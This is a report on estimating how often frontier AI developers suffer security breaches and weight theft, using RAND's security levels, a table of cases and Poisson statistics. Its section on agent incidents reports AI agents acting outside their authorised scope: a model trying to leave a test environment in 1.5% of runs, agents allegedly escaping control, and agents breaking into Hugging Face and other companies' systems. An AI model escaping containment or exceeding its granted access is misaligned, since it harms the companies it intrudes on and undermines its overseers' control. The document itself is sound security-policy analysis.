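# Estimating how often security breaches happen at frontier AI developers, and setting thresholds for protecting model weights

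## What model weights are and why the rate of breaches matters

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The files that hold its trained models are among the most valuable things it owns, because anyone who copies them can run the models. How much protection they need depends in part on how often intruders and disloyal employees succeed against such companies. That rate is hard to estimate because there are only a few frontier developers, their histories are short, and a company that loses data may not notice or may not disclose it. The estimate therefore relies on longer records from other areas, such as pathogen laboratories, nuclear sites and espionage cases.

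### What a thief would take

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called the model weights, and produces a prediction of the text that should follow. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the predictions are good.

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture, meaning the order in which the arithmetic happens. RAND thinks a thief might work out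 the architecture from the structure of the weights.

The weight files are mostly in data centres, though not always in one place. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations another organisation runs on its own machines. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the strictest grade of protection, said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, a habit she expected to fade.

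The size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect than a password or a design idea, which can be stolen in an instant. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes. Sending out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second, so a company that limits how fast data can leave its network has more time to notice a theft.

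### Why this loss is unlike most others

A thief who steals model weights copies them, so the original stays in place and the developer's service keeps running. The developer can find out only by catching the copying in a log or through an alarm, or by later finding the model somewhere it should not be. RAND notes that most of the well-resourced groups that settle inside a victim's network stay there for years before anyone discovers them.

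A developer can't disable leaked weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because it has no control over copies on other people's disks. In 2024, RAND wrote of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The developer also can't supervise how a stolen copy is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban accounts. But once outsiders hold the weights, they can bypass the model's safeguards, as Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, explains in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Cappos was talking about models that companies publish on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a stolen closed model would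 carry similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations, and that closed models are on average more capable. By contrast, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), tricking a model through its prompts may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but never gives the attacker an unconstrained copy.

For model weights, the quantity to estimate is the chance of at least one theft while the model is still worth stealing. The first theft of a given model does most of the damage, because the thief can then make more copies for free. A shop owner has more reason to track the yearly total, since each theft from a shop costs about as much as the last.

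### RAND's grades of attacker and of defence

Calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND therefore defined two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades an attacking operation by its people, time, money and prior access. Security level (SL1 to SL5) grades a system by the strongest of these operations it should withstand. The table describes each attacker and gives one measure from RAND's benchmark for the matching security level. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

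| Grade | The attacker | One measure at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one person with limited security skills spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1: staff need a second proof of identity besides a password to log in. |
| 2 | OC2: one capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2: the company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. |
| 3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider acts from within. | SL3: even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. |
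| 4 | OC4: a hundred specialists with a state behind them spend a year and up to $10 million. | SL4: hardware caps the speed at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. |
| 5 | OC5: a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5: except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no link to the outside world. |

An insider here is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or is used by others. RAND put insiders in the same grade as criminal syndicates because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

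RAND defines its security levels in words rather than probabilities. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND did ask experts to score the feasibility of 38 ways of attacking, but each score concerns a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, most people would say a system is likely to thwart an operation if it stops 95% of operations of that grade. But if ten independent operations of that grade come in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. RAND says that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets, but nobody outside those governments knows how many are aimed at AI companies.

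RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Work towards it has continued since, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites both RAND's report and American government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company had published such a figure.

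RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scales to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A thief who steals weights can run that one model immediately, whereas a thief who steals an insight needs enough chips and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build. Insights are also harder to guard because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation, which limits on data flow can't prevent. A company can lose valuable insights several times without ever losing its weights, so the rate of one kind of loss is a poor estimate of the other.

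### Base rates, with an example

A base rate is how often an event happens per unit of exposure in a defined group, before considering the details of a particular case. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event to happen during the period counted. If burglars break into 100 of a town's 20,000 homes in one year, the exposure is 20,000 home-years and the base rate is 100 divided by 20,000, or 0.5% per home per year.

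Someone who has just moved to a town has no history of burglaries at their new home to go on, so they start from the town's burglary rate and adjust it, upwards if a back window doesn't lock. The town's homes are their reference class, which is a group of comparable sites or events whose rate they use as a starting point. The choice of reference class is debatable. Detached houses on the edge of town might be burgled twice as often as flats in the centre, so the newcomer has to decide which group their home resembles.

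For AI companies, the main unit of exposure is the developer-year, which is one frontier developer operating for one year. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, which is very little data. The same problem arises with five houses on a street in the same town, also over four years. At the town's burglary rate of 0.5% per house per year, the chance that none of the five is burgled is about 90%. If the street's true rate were ten times higher, at 5% a year, that chance would still be about 36%. Four years without a burglary are therefore only weak evidence that the street is safe.

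The comparison with burglary makes the AI case look better than it is in one respect. Burglars mostly take what is easy to steal, but intelligence services choose targets for what they hold, and frontier models have been growing more valuable. A breach rate from earlier years may therefore be too low for later ones, even if everyone counted correctly.

### Two kinds of threshold

A developer or regulator needs a threshold to act on such a rate, and the term refers to two different kinds of cutoff.

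A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger protection becomes due. An example would be a rule that once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, its developer must reach SL3. The rule refers to what the model can do and leaves the likelihood of theft unstated. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected size of a harm, for instance no more than one weight theft in 1,000 developer-years. (Both examples are invented.)

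The first kind is easier to apply, since a company can test a model's abilities before release. But somebody has to choose the level of protection for each ability, and without a risk threshold that choice rests on judgement alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic on this point. The policy it reviewed required a model of a certain ability to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal its weights. The paper found only a vague estimate of the resources that containment should receive, and asked for a number that the protective measures would have to meet. That request is fair, but such a number can constrain a company only if someone can estimate whether the company meets it.

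### What the rate would settle

The rate of breaches matters largely because protection costs money and slows research. Otherwise, every developer would go straight to SL5. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes, in which each person sees only a fragment of the work, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" at AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints of protecting research know-how to become noticeable at the third level. Their benchmark for the fifth level includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

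The experts disagreed over whether strong security was worth the expense for a particular organisation. Those who wanted it did not generally deny that it was expensive, nor did those who stressed the expense generally deny that it was needed. Debating the security measures themselves cannot resolve this, because the benefit of a security level is the amount by which it lowers the chance of theft, multiplied by the harm a theft would do. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the yearly chance of theft to a quarter of what it was. A company that started at 4% would lower its yearly chance by three percentage points, while one that started at 0.4% would accept the same isolation and slower research for a reduction of 0.3 points.

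RAND says that some of the measures for the top security level may take years to put in place. This makes the decision harder, because a developer has to commit to them based on a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

There is little direct evidence of how often breaches happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and the companies' own records are mostly private. At the end of September 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna, a senior member of the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a letter for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

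An estimate has to proceed without those records. Its steps run in this order:

1. Define an incident and count the known ones. An attempt that fails, a breach that exposes nothing important, a loss of secrets and a theft of weights need separate counts, and so do events in which an AI system itself acts outside its authorised scope.
2. Divide each count by the developer-years behind it and fit a rate, with a range of uncertainty that suits a count of zero or one.
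3. Correct for what stays hidden, using the chance that a breach which happened is both noticed and made public.
4. Collect rates from reference classes with longer histories: pathogen laboratories, nuclear sites, insider espionage, and intrusions into large organisations.
5. Adjust the borrowed rates for the ways in which an AI developer differs from those places, including who attacks it and how well it defends itself.
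6. Set the resulting range against a risk threshold, find the lowest security level that meets it, and compare that level with what companies have promised and what the law requires.

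## What counts as an incident, and the public record at AI developers

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. These figures can both be right because they count different things. Mills's sources were describing AI models that took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic, often during tests, while the safety report's figure covers people stealing weight files. Anyone estimating a yearly rate has to choose which kind of incident to count first, and that choice changes the answer more than any later calculation.

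### Four classes of incident

Human incidents fall into four classes, in rising order of severity:

- An attempt is a try at unauthorised access to a developer's internal systems, offices or communications.
- A breach is an attempt that succeeds.
- A loss of secrets is a breach that exposes sensitive technical information, such as how the company trained a model.
- A weight theft is a copy of the weights leaving the developer's control without its consent.

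Each class contains the ones below it in the list, so a weight theft is also a breach, and every breach began as an attempt. As an invented example, suppose a company's staff receive 10,000 fraudulent emails in a year asking for their passwords. Five people reply with their passwords, and the intruder gets into their accounts and finds a design document through one of them, but doesn't reach the weights. That company had 10,000 attempts, five breaches, one loss of secrets and no weight theft, and a newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures.

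Attempts can't be counted from public sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters, in an investigation that NDTV carried, that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, but companies rarely announce the attacks they stop. There is also no agreed unit for counting attempts. If one group sends 10,000 emails, that could count as one attempt or 10,000. The public record includes only the failed attempts that became news, so any rate calculated from it would be meaningless. The other three classes can be counted, at least roughly.

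Some events sit on the edge of a class, and the count needs a rule for each kind:

- If an intruder reaches only customers' contact details, the event is a breach. It becomes a loss of secrets when the information would help a rival build, copy or run a model.
- If a company leaves files open to the public by mistake, nobody has broken in. A strict count leaves such an accident out, although the secrets are just as exposed.
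- If the intruder is a researcher whom the company pays to find flaws, the event says something about the company's defences but little about how often enemies attack.
- If a criminal uses a company's model to attack somebody else, the victim has suffered the breach and the developer has not. AI Incident Database's *Anthropic*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a 2025 espionage campaign of this sort, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 targets.

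That catalogue doesn't contain a ready-made count of security breaches at AI developers. Its entry for Anthropic lists three incidents that harmed the company: a campaign by competitors to train on Claude's answers, some wrong citations in a court filing, and an episode in which a model posted information online during a test. None of them is a break-in by a person. The catalogue's maintainers set out to record harm from AI systems, not thefts from AI companies.

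### When the AI system is the intruder

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, and an agent incident is one in which it acts outside the scope its developer authorised. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of incidents Mills describes are of this kind. They happened both in internal tests and in the real world, and they include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some came from exercises in which the company was trying to make its model misbehave. According to Mills's sources, most are not known to have done any harm outside the company.

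These events need a separate series, mainly because they increase with the number of agent runs, which makes developer-years the wrong measure of exposure. Mills cites Anthropic's published tests of its model Opus 5.5, which tried to leave a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. At 1.5%, 200,000 runs of that kind would produce 3,000 incidents, and a company that doubled its testing would double its total without becoming less secure.

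Other counts of agent incidents are far lower. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists three such incidents for Anthropic in 2026, one dated April and two July. These counts include only events that a prosecutor thought worth pleading or that reached the press. Even a single event can be hard to count. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the most severe the company had seen, involved hundreds of agents and one victim, so it could be counted as one incident or as hundreds.

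The victims are different too. In the Hugging Face case and the two July incidents at Anthropic, agents got into other companies' systems, so the developer was the source of the breach. The rate of such events would help estimate the risk to companies like Hugging Face, but it doesn't directly show how often thieves get into OpenAI.

An incident would belong to both series if an agent copied its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. This would be weight theft under the definition above, which applies regardless of who or what takes the weights. Anthropic said that the model in the April incident had not accessed its own weights or the company's internal systems.

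People also use AI agents to break into systems. These cases count as human breaches because a person chose the target. Two of the 2026 cases below are of this kind.

### Two leaks of weights

Two older leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, come closest to a weight theft. RAND was referring to these companies when it wrote of models that had leaked and could not be recovered. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a public model-hosting site. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

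LLaMA's weights were hardly closed when they leaked, because Meta had already sent copies to outsiders. From then on, the only protection for the weights was the recipients' promise not to pass them along. The leak is evidence of how long such a promise lasts among a large group of strangers, but not of how hard it is to break into Meta.

Miqu is harder to classify because Mistral had not published its weights, and RAND includes weights installed on another organisation's machines among those a developer has to protect. But the customer held its copy legitimately, and nobody had to get past Mistral's own defences. Mensch also described it as an old model that the company had distributed rather freely.

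Counting only weights stolen from the developer itself gives zero incidents, and counting every leak gives two. RAND's one or two cases and the safety report's zero are consistent, because RAND counted leaks and the safety report counted only confirmed thefts. Zero is the better starting point for a developer that never lets its weights leave its own data centres. For a developer that installs models on its customers' computers, Miqu is the most relevant event on record.

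The number of confirmed weight thefts was still zero in December 2026, although several break-ins had become public during the year. Anthropic said that the intruder in its largest case had not reached its weights. OpenAI made a weaker statement about its own largest case, saying it had "no indications" that a suspected employee had taken any. That statement covers only what OpenAI has found so far, and a later section discusses how often companies detect such thefts.

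### Secrets, and smaller losses

Google's loss of secrets is the best documented, because a jury examined the evidence. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, NDTV reported. The indictment dated the copying from May 2022 to May 2023, and police arrested him in March 2024. The case could therefore be counted in any of four calendar years. Counting it by date of conviction would overstate the problem in 2026 and understate it in 2023. It makes more sense to use the date of the act, although in this case the act spanned 2022 and 2023.

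Also in 2023, somebody from outside OpenAI broke into its systems and obtained information on GPT-4. According to the company, the intruder got no further than channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that all its staff could read. But five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. They also said that anyone who could open its code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code was in one shared store. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

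If both accounts are accurate, a breach at OpenAI could very easily lead to a loss of secrets, but the weights were much harder to reach. The share of breaches that end in weight theft depends on how a company stores its files, and a company that stored secrets carelessly may have stored its weights with care. Estimating weight theft by applying a fixed share to the breach rate, which has some data behind it, would therefore be unreliable.

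The recording device at OpenAI is harder to classify. On 30 September 2026 the company discovered a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI believes that the device had been there for a few days and that the engineer planned to plant others. He is charged with using "or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept conversations, so a conviction would not establish whether anybody outside the room heard a meeting. On the evidence so far, the incident counts as an attempt, but it would count as a loss of secrets if the device recorded executives discussing the company's technology.

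Anthropic had several less serious cases in 2026. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on company documents that anyone could open on the internet. Some described an unreleased model that Anthropic considered its most capable yet, and the company then confirmed to the magazine that it was testing such a model. No intruder was involved. Most of the documents were leftovers from blog posts, and the passages on the model came from plans for product announcements. A rival could learn from them that a stronger model was coming, but not how to build it.

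In April the press reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. Someone who can prompt a model without permission can use its abilities, which may be serious enough if it has strong hacking skills. But that person doesn't have the weights, and the developer can shut them out, so the case is a breach at most.

The remaining two cases involved researchers working under bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2026, three researchers at the firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help them get into several OpenAI employees' accounts, and from one account they reached OpenAI's private code on GitHub. They told reporters that they stopped there without reading or downloading any source code, and OpenAI paid them $6,500, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*.

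A startup called Cathedral went further at Anthropic in October. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days to get in and failed, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours. The agents opened meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off the access the same day, and that the agents could not reach source code or weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the scheme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models, according to NDTV, whereas Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records.

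A strict count should exclude both. Companies invite bug-bounty researchers, so the number who take part depends on the size of the bounty and the publicity on offer, and is a poor guide to espionage. Their success is still worrying, because any hostile group with the same skills and tools could have done what Hacktron did in July, and might have kept quiet about it.

Microsoft's case also raises the question of which companies to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example of other breaches at leading AI companies. In the best-known such case, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, hackers working for the Russian state had been reading senior staff's email since November 2023. It is debatable whether this was a breach "at an AI developer" in any useful sense, because Microsoft also sells operating systems, office software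 and email to much of the world, and governments would spy on it even if it had never trained a model.

### The cases together

Each case in the table has two classifications. The strict one counts only intrusions by uninvited humans, and only what a court or the company has confirmed. It excludes a leak by a licensed recipient. The wide one uses the more serious class wherever there is doubt.

| When it happened | Developer and event | Strict class | Wide class | Source |
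|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google: an employee copied confidential files on AI technology | Loss of secrets | Loss of secrets | NDTV |
| February–March 2023 | Meta: somebody posted the LLaMA weights online | Not counted | Weight theft | Press reports that RAND cites |
| 2023 | OpenAI: an outsider took details of GPT-4 | Loss of secrets | Loss of secrets | NDTV |
| From November 2023 | Microsoft: state hackers read staff email | Breach | Breach | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
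| January 2024 | Mistral: a customer's employee leaked "Miqu" | Not counted | Weight theft | Press reports that RAND cites |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: documents on an unreleased model lay open to the public | Not counted | Loss of secrets | Fortune |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos | Not counted | Breach | Press reports |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: bug-bounty researchers reached its private code environment | Not counted | Breach | The Indian Express |
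| September 2026 | OpenAI: an engineer allegedly planted a recording device, which he denies | Attempt | Loss of secrets | The Korea Times |
| October 2026 | Anthropic: a startup entered business systems under a bug bounty | Not counted | Loss of secrets | TechRadar |

The strict column lists one attempt, one breach, two losses of secrets and no thefts of model weights. The wide column lists three breaches, five losses of secrets and two weight thefts.

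This list covers prominent cases, and a longer search would find more. It omits leaks of customer data at developers' suppliers and lawsuits over departing staff, such as the one Elon Musk's company xAI brought in 2025 against a former engineer it accused of taking secrets. Adding cases like these would raise the wide counts, but it would raise the strict counts only if a court or a company confirmed them.

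### Why distillation is a separate matter

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and adjusts its own model's weights until that model answers similarly. The practice is common and often legitimate. For example, a developer may distil its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a separate matter, though American officials describe it in terms close to theft. The fullest public account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models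 since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used ordinary customer access, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests.

During distillation, the stronger model's weights stay on its developer's servers, where the model answers the distiller's questions as it would any customer's. The distiller trains a separate model, which resembles the original on the kinds of questions the distiller asked. This requires a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. Someone who steals the weights needs no training run and gets everything the original can do, including abilities the developer never offered to customers.

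One example in the advisory shows the difference between distilling a model and obtaining its weights. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI distilled several models, including GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download free. According to the agencies, Moonshot still wanted the model's outputs as training material.

The defences against distillation and weight theft barely overlap either. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and unusual volumes of traffic, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. Those measures would not hinder an intruder who is already inside the network that stores the weights. A developer could also reach RAND's highest security level and still lose ground to distillers, because the levels concern who can copy the files, and a distiller needs only a customer's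 access. Adding distillation to the count of thefts would therefore overstate the case for securing weights, since securing them cannot prevent distillation.

Distillation only indirectly affects how well developers need to guard their weights. A rival that can learn most of what it wants from a model's answers has less reason to risk stealing the file. But a government weighing industrial policy should count both distillation and theft. The agencies say that distillation shortened the Chinese companies' development times and cut their costs. If the fear is that a rival country catches up, theft and distillation do similar damage, and a count that ignores distillation misses most of the loss.

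Counting distillation as a breach would also make the total unreliable. The companies evaded geographic restrictions and broke the terms of use, so one could call their access unauthorised, but the number of breaches would depend on whether one counted companies, accounts or exchanges. The agencies name six companies. In an earlier complaint, which the AI Incident Database records under February 2026, Anthropic named three of them and reported thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent, since it puts DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek drew on.

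### Counting developer-years

Counting developer-years requires deciding which companies are frontier developers and when each one became worth stealing from.

Starting in 2023 makes sense because ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, made the value of these models obvious, including to foreign governments. The table of cases also starts in 2023. The period covers four years for any company active throughout, if 2026 is counted as a full year.

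A short list of developers would consist of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gives 12 developer-years. Adding Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives the five companies to which Congressman Khanna addressed his letter. xAI began work during 2023, so it is fair to count it from 2024, which brings the total to 19 developer-years. A long list would add Microsoft, Mistral and the six Chinese companies that the American agencies named. Those 13 companies make 47 developer-years if the five founded in 2023 are counted from 2024.

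Moving the starting date has a similar effect. Someone who thinks large language models became worth stealing in 2020 could count seven years each for OpenAI and Google and six for Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). That makes 20 developer-years from three companies, almost the same total as five companies give from 2023. But the additional years come from a time when few spies had heard of Anthropic, and they lower the average.

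A company belongs in the denominator only if its breaches would show up in the numerator. The main problem with the long list is that some companies on it may not meet this condition. If an intruder took secrets from StepFun in Shanghai, English-language newspapers would quite possibly never report it. In that case, StepFun adds three apparently safe years to the total only because nobody was watching. The same concern applies less strongly to xAI and Meta.

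A developer-year is a rather crude unit for insider incidents. A company with 5,000 employees has ten times as many potential insider threats as one with 500, and the leading developers have grown enormously since 2023. Employee-years would suit these cases better, and figures borrowed from government agencies with known headcounts will need converting to employee-years.

### The rates

The rates below are the counts divided by the three totals, in events per developer-year. The first figure in each range uses the strict classification and the second uses the wide one. Each class includes anything more serious, so "breach or worse" includes losses of secrets and weight thefts. Each row counts only events at the companies on its list.

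| Developers counted | Developer-years | Breach or worse | Loss of secrets or worse | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 12 | 0.17–0.58 (2 to 7 events) | 0.17–0.42 (2 to 5) | 0 (none) |
| The same, with Meta and xAI | 19 | 0.11–0.42 (2 to 8) | 0.11–0.32 (2 to 6) | 0–0.05 (0 to 1) |
| All thirteen | 47 | 0.06–0.21 (3 to 10) | 0.04–0.15 (2 to 7) | 0–0.04 (0 to 2) |

The highest rate of breaches is about nine times the lowest, and for losses of secrets the factor is about ten. These spreads come entirely from differences in definitions, which depend on whether an invited hacker counts, whether a leak is a theft, and whether Alibaba is a frontier developer. They don't include the uncertainty due to chance, which is large with only two events.

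The middle row is the most defensible one to use here. It covers the American companies whose weights are the most likely targets, and the press watches all five closely enough that a known breach would probably make the news. On the strict reading, it gives a rate of roughly one loss of secrets per ten developer-years, or about one every two years across the five companies. This rate counts only confirmed, publicly known losses, and both of those took place by 2023, so it may seem implausibly low.

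The count of zero weight thefts is the most important figure, but we can conclude the least from it, because 19 developer-years without a theft are compatible with both a very low rate and a fairly high one. Working out how high the rate could be takes some probability theory.

The figures also average over four years in which a good deal changed, and the two readings give opposite trends. On the wide reading, the three companies on the short list had two breaches or worse in the nine developer-years up to the end of 2025 and five in the three developer-years of 2026, a rise from 0.2 to 1.7 per developer-year. On the strict reading, they had two in the first period and none in the second. The wide figure partly reflects the recent growth in using AI agents to test AI companies' security under bug bounties, along with closer attention from reporters. The strict figure lags behind events, since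 a jury did not confirm what happened at Google in 2022 and 2023 until January 2026, and a theft from the summer of 2026 might not reach a court before 2029. Defences are changing as well. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to NDTV, so its defences next year will differ somewhat from those it had when it lost the details of GPT-4.

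## Estimating a rate from few or no events

With no confirmed weight thefts, dividing thefts by developer-years gives a rate of zero, which hardly anyone believes. The clean record still rules out some rates, because if thefts were very common, there would probably have been one by now. Working out which rates it rules out requires a model of how rare events occur, usually the Poisson model, which insurers and engineers use for fires, floods and equipment failures.

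### The Poisson model

Suppose thefts happen at a rate of λ (lambda) per developer-year. If we divide the year into n short intervals, each with a chance λ/n of a theft, the chance of no theft all year is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λ. With a rate of 0.1 and intervals of one day, (1 − 0.1/365)³⁶⁵ and exp(−0.1) are both about 0.905.

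Over T developer-years, the chance of no theft is exp(−λT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−λT). The chance of exactly k thefts is (λT)ᵏ exp(−λT) / k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.

A rate of 0.1 thefts a year gives a 9.5% chance of at least one theft in the year, and a rate of 2 gives an 86% chance. The rate and the probability are nearly equal when the rate is small, so writing a rate of 0.1 as "10% a year" does little harm.

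The model assumes that events are independent, so a theft at one developer doesn't change the chance of a theft elsewhere or later. It also assumes that the rate is constant, so every developer-year carries the same risk. Neither assumption is quite true of theft, but the simple case shows how little a short record can establish even when both hold.

### No thefts in 30 developer-years

As an invented example, take six developers that have each operated for five years without a weight theft. That makes 30 developer-years and no events. (The example assumes that somebody would have noticed a theft, which the next section questions.)

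If the true rate were 50% a year, the chance of such a clean record would be exp(−15), or about one in three million, so a rate that high can be ruled out. Lower rates make a clean record more likely. The conventional 95% upper bound is the rate λ at which T years without an event would have only a 5% chance. Solving exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T, which is known as the rule of three. For 30 developer-years, the bound is 3/30, or 10% a year. For the 19 developer-years counted earlier for five real companies, it would be about 16%.

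Doctors know the rule well because they also have to estimate the risk of complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero. After 50 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 6%. They gave the rule for more than 30 patients because it is slightly off for small groups when each patient either has the complication or doesn't. For a Poisson rate, it works at any exposure.

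The 10% bound means that if the true rate were above 10%, the chance of seeing no breaches would have been at most 1 in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 10%, or even that there is a 95% chance that it is below 10%.

Combining several upper bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an analyst splits the record by route and finds no thefts by insiders and none by outside hackers in 30 developer-years. Each route has an upper bound of 10%, and adding them gives 20%, although the same 30 years without any theft support a bound of 10% for both routes together. With five routes, the sum would be 50%.

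The paper also criticizes comparisons that use the rule of three for a group with no events and a plain average for a group with some, because the two figures measure different things. For example, five developer-years under a new security regime without a theft give an upper bound of 60%, while thirty developer-years under the old regime with one theft give an average of 3.3%. Anyone who compared these figures directly would conclude that the new regime was eighteen times worse, but its upper bound is high only because its record is short.

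### Starting from a prior

A company deciding how much to spend on security needs a best guess of the breach rate as well as an upper bound. Bayesian statistics provides a best guess, but it requires stating beforehand how plausible each rate is. This initial judgment is called the prior, and combining it with the breach record gives the posterior.

The convenient prior for the rate of Poisson events is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). It gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Observing k events in T years multiplies that weight by the probability of seeing k events in that time, which is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λT). The product is proportional to λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T)λ), which is the form of Gamma(a + k, b + T). Updating therefore means adding the number of new events to a and the new years of exposure to b. A prior of Gamma(2, 50) behaves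 as if the analyst had already seen two events in 50 years.

Analysts with no earlier evidence commonly use the Jeffreys prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), because setting both a and b to zero would again give a rate of exactly zero when the record has no events. Harold Jeffreys derived the prior from the requirement that the answer shouldn't depend on how the analyst phrases the question, so estimating thefts per year leads to the same conclusions as estimating years between thefts.

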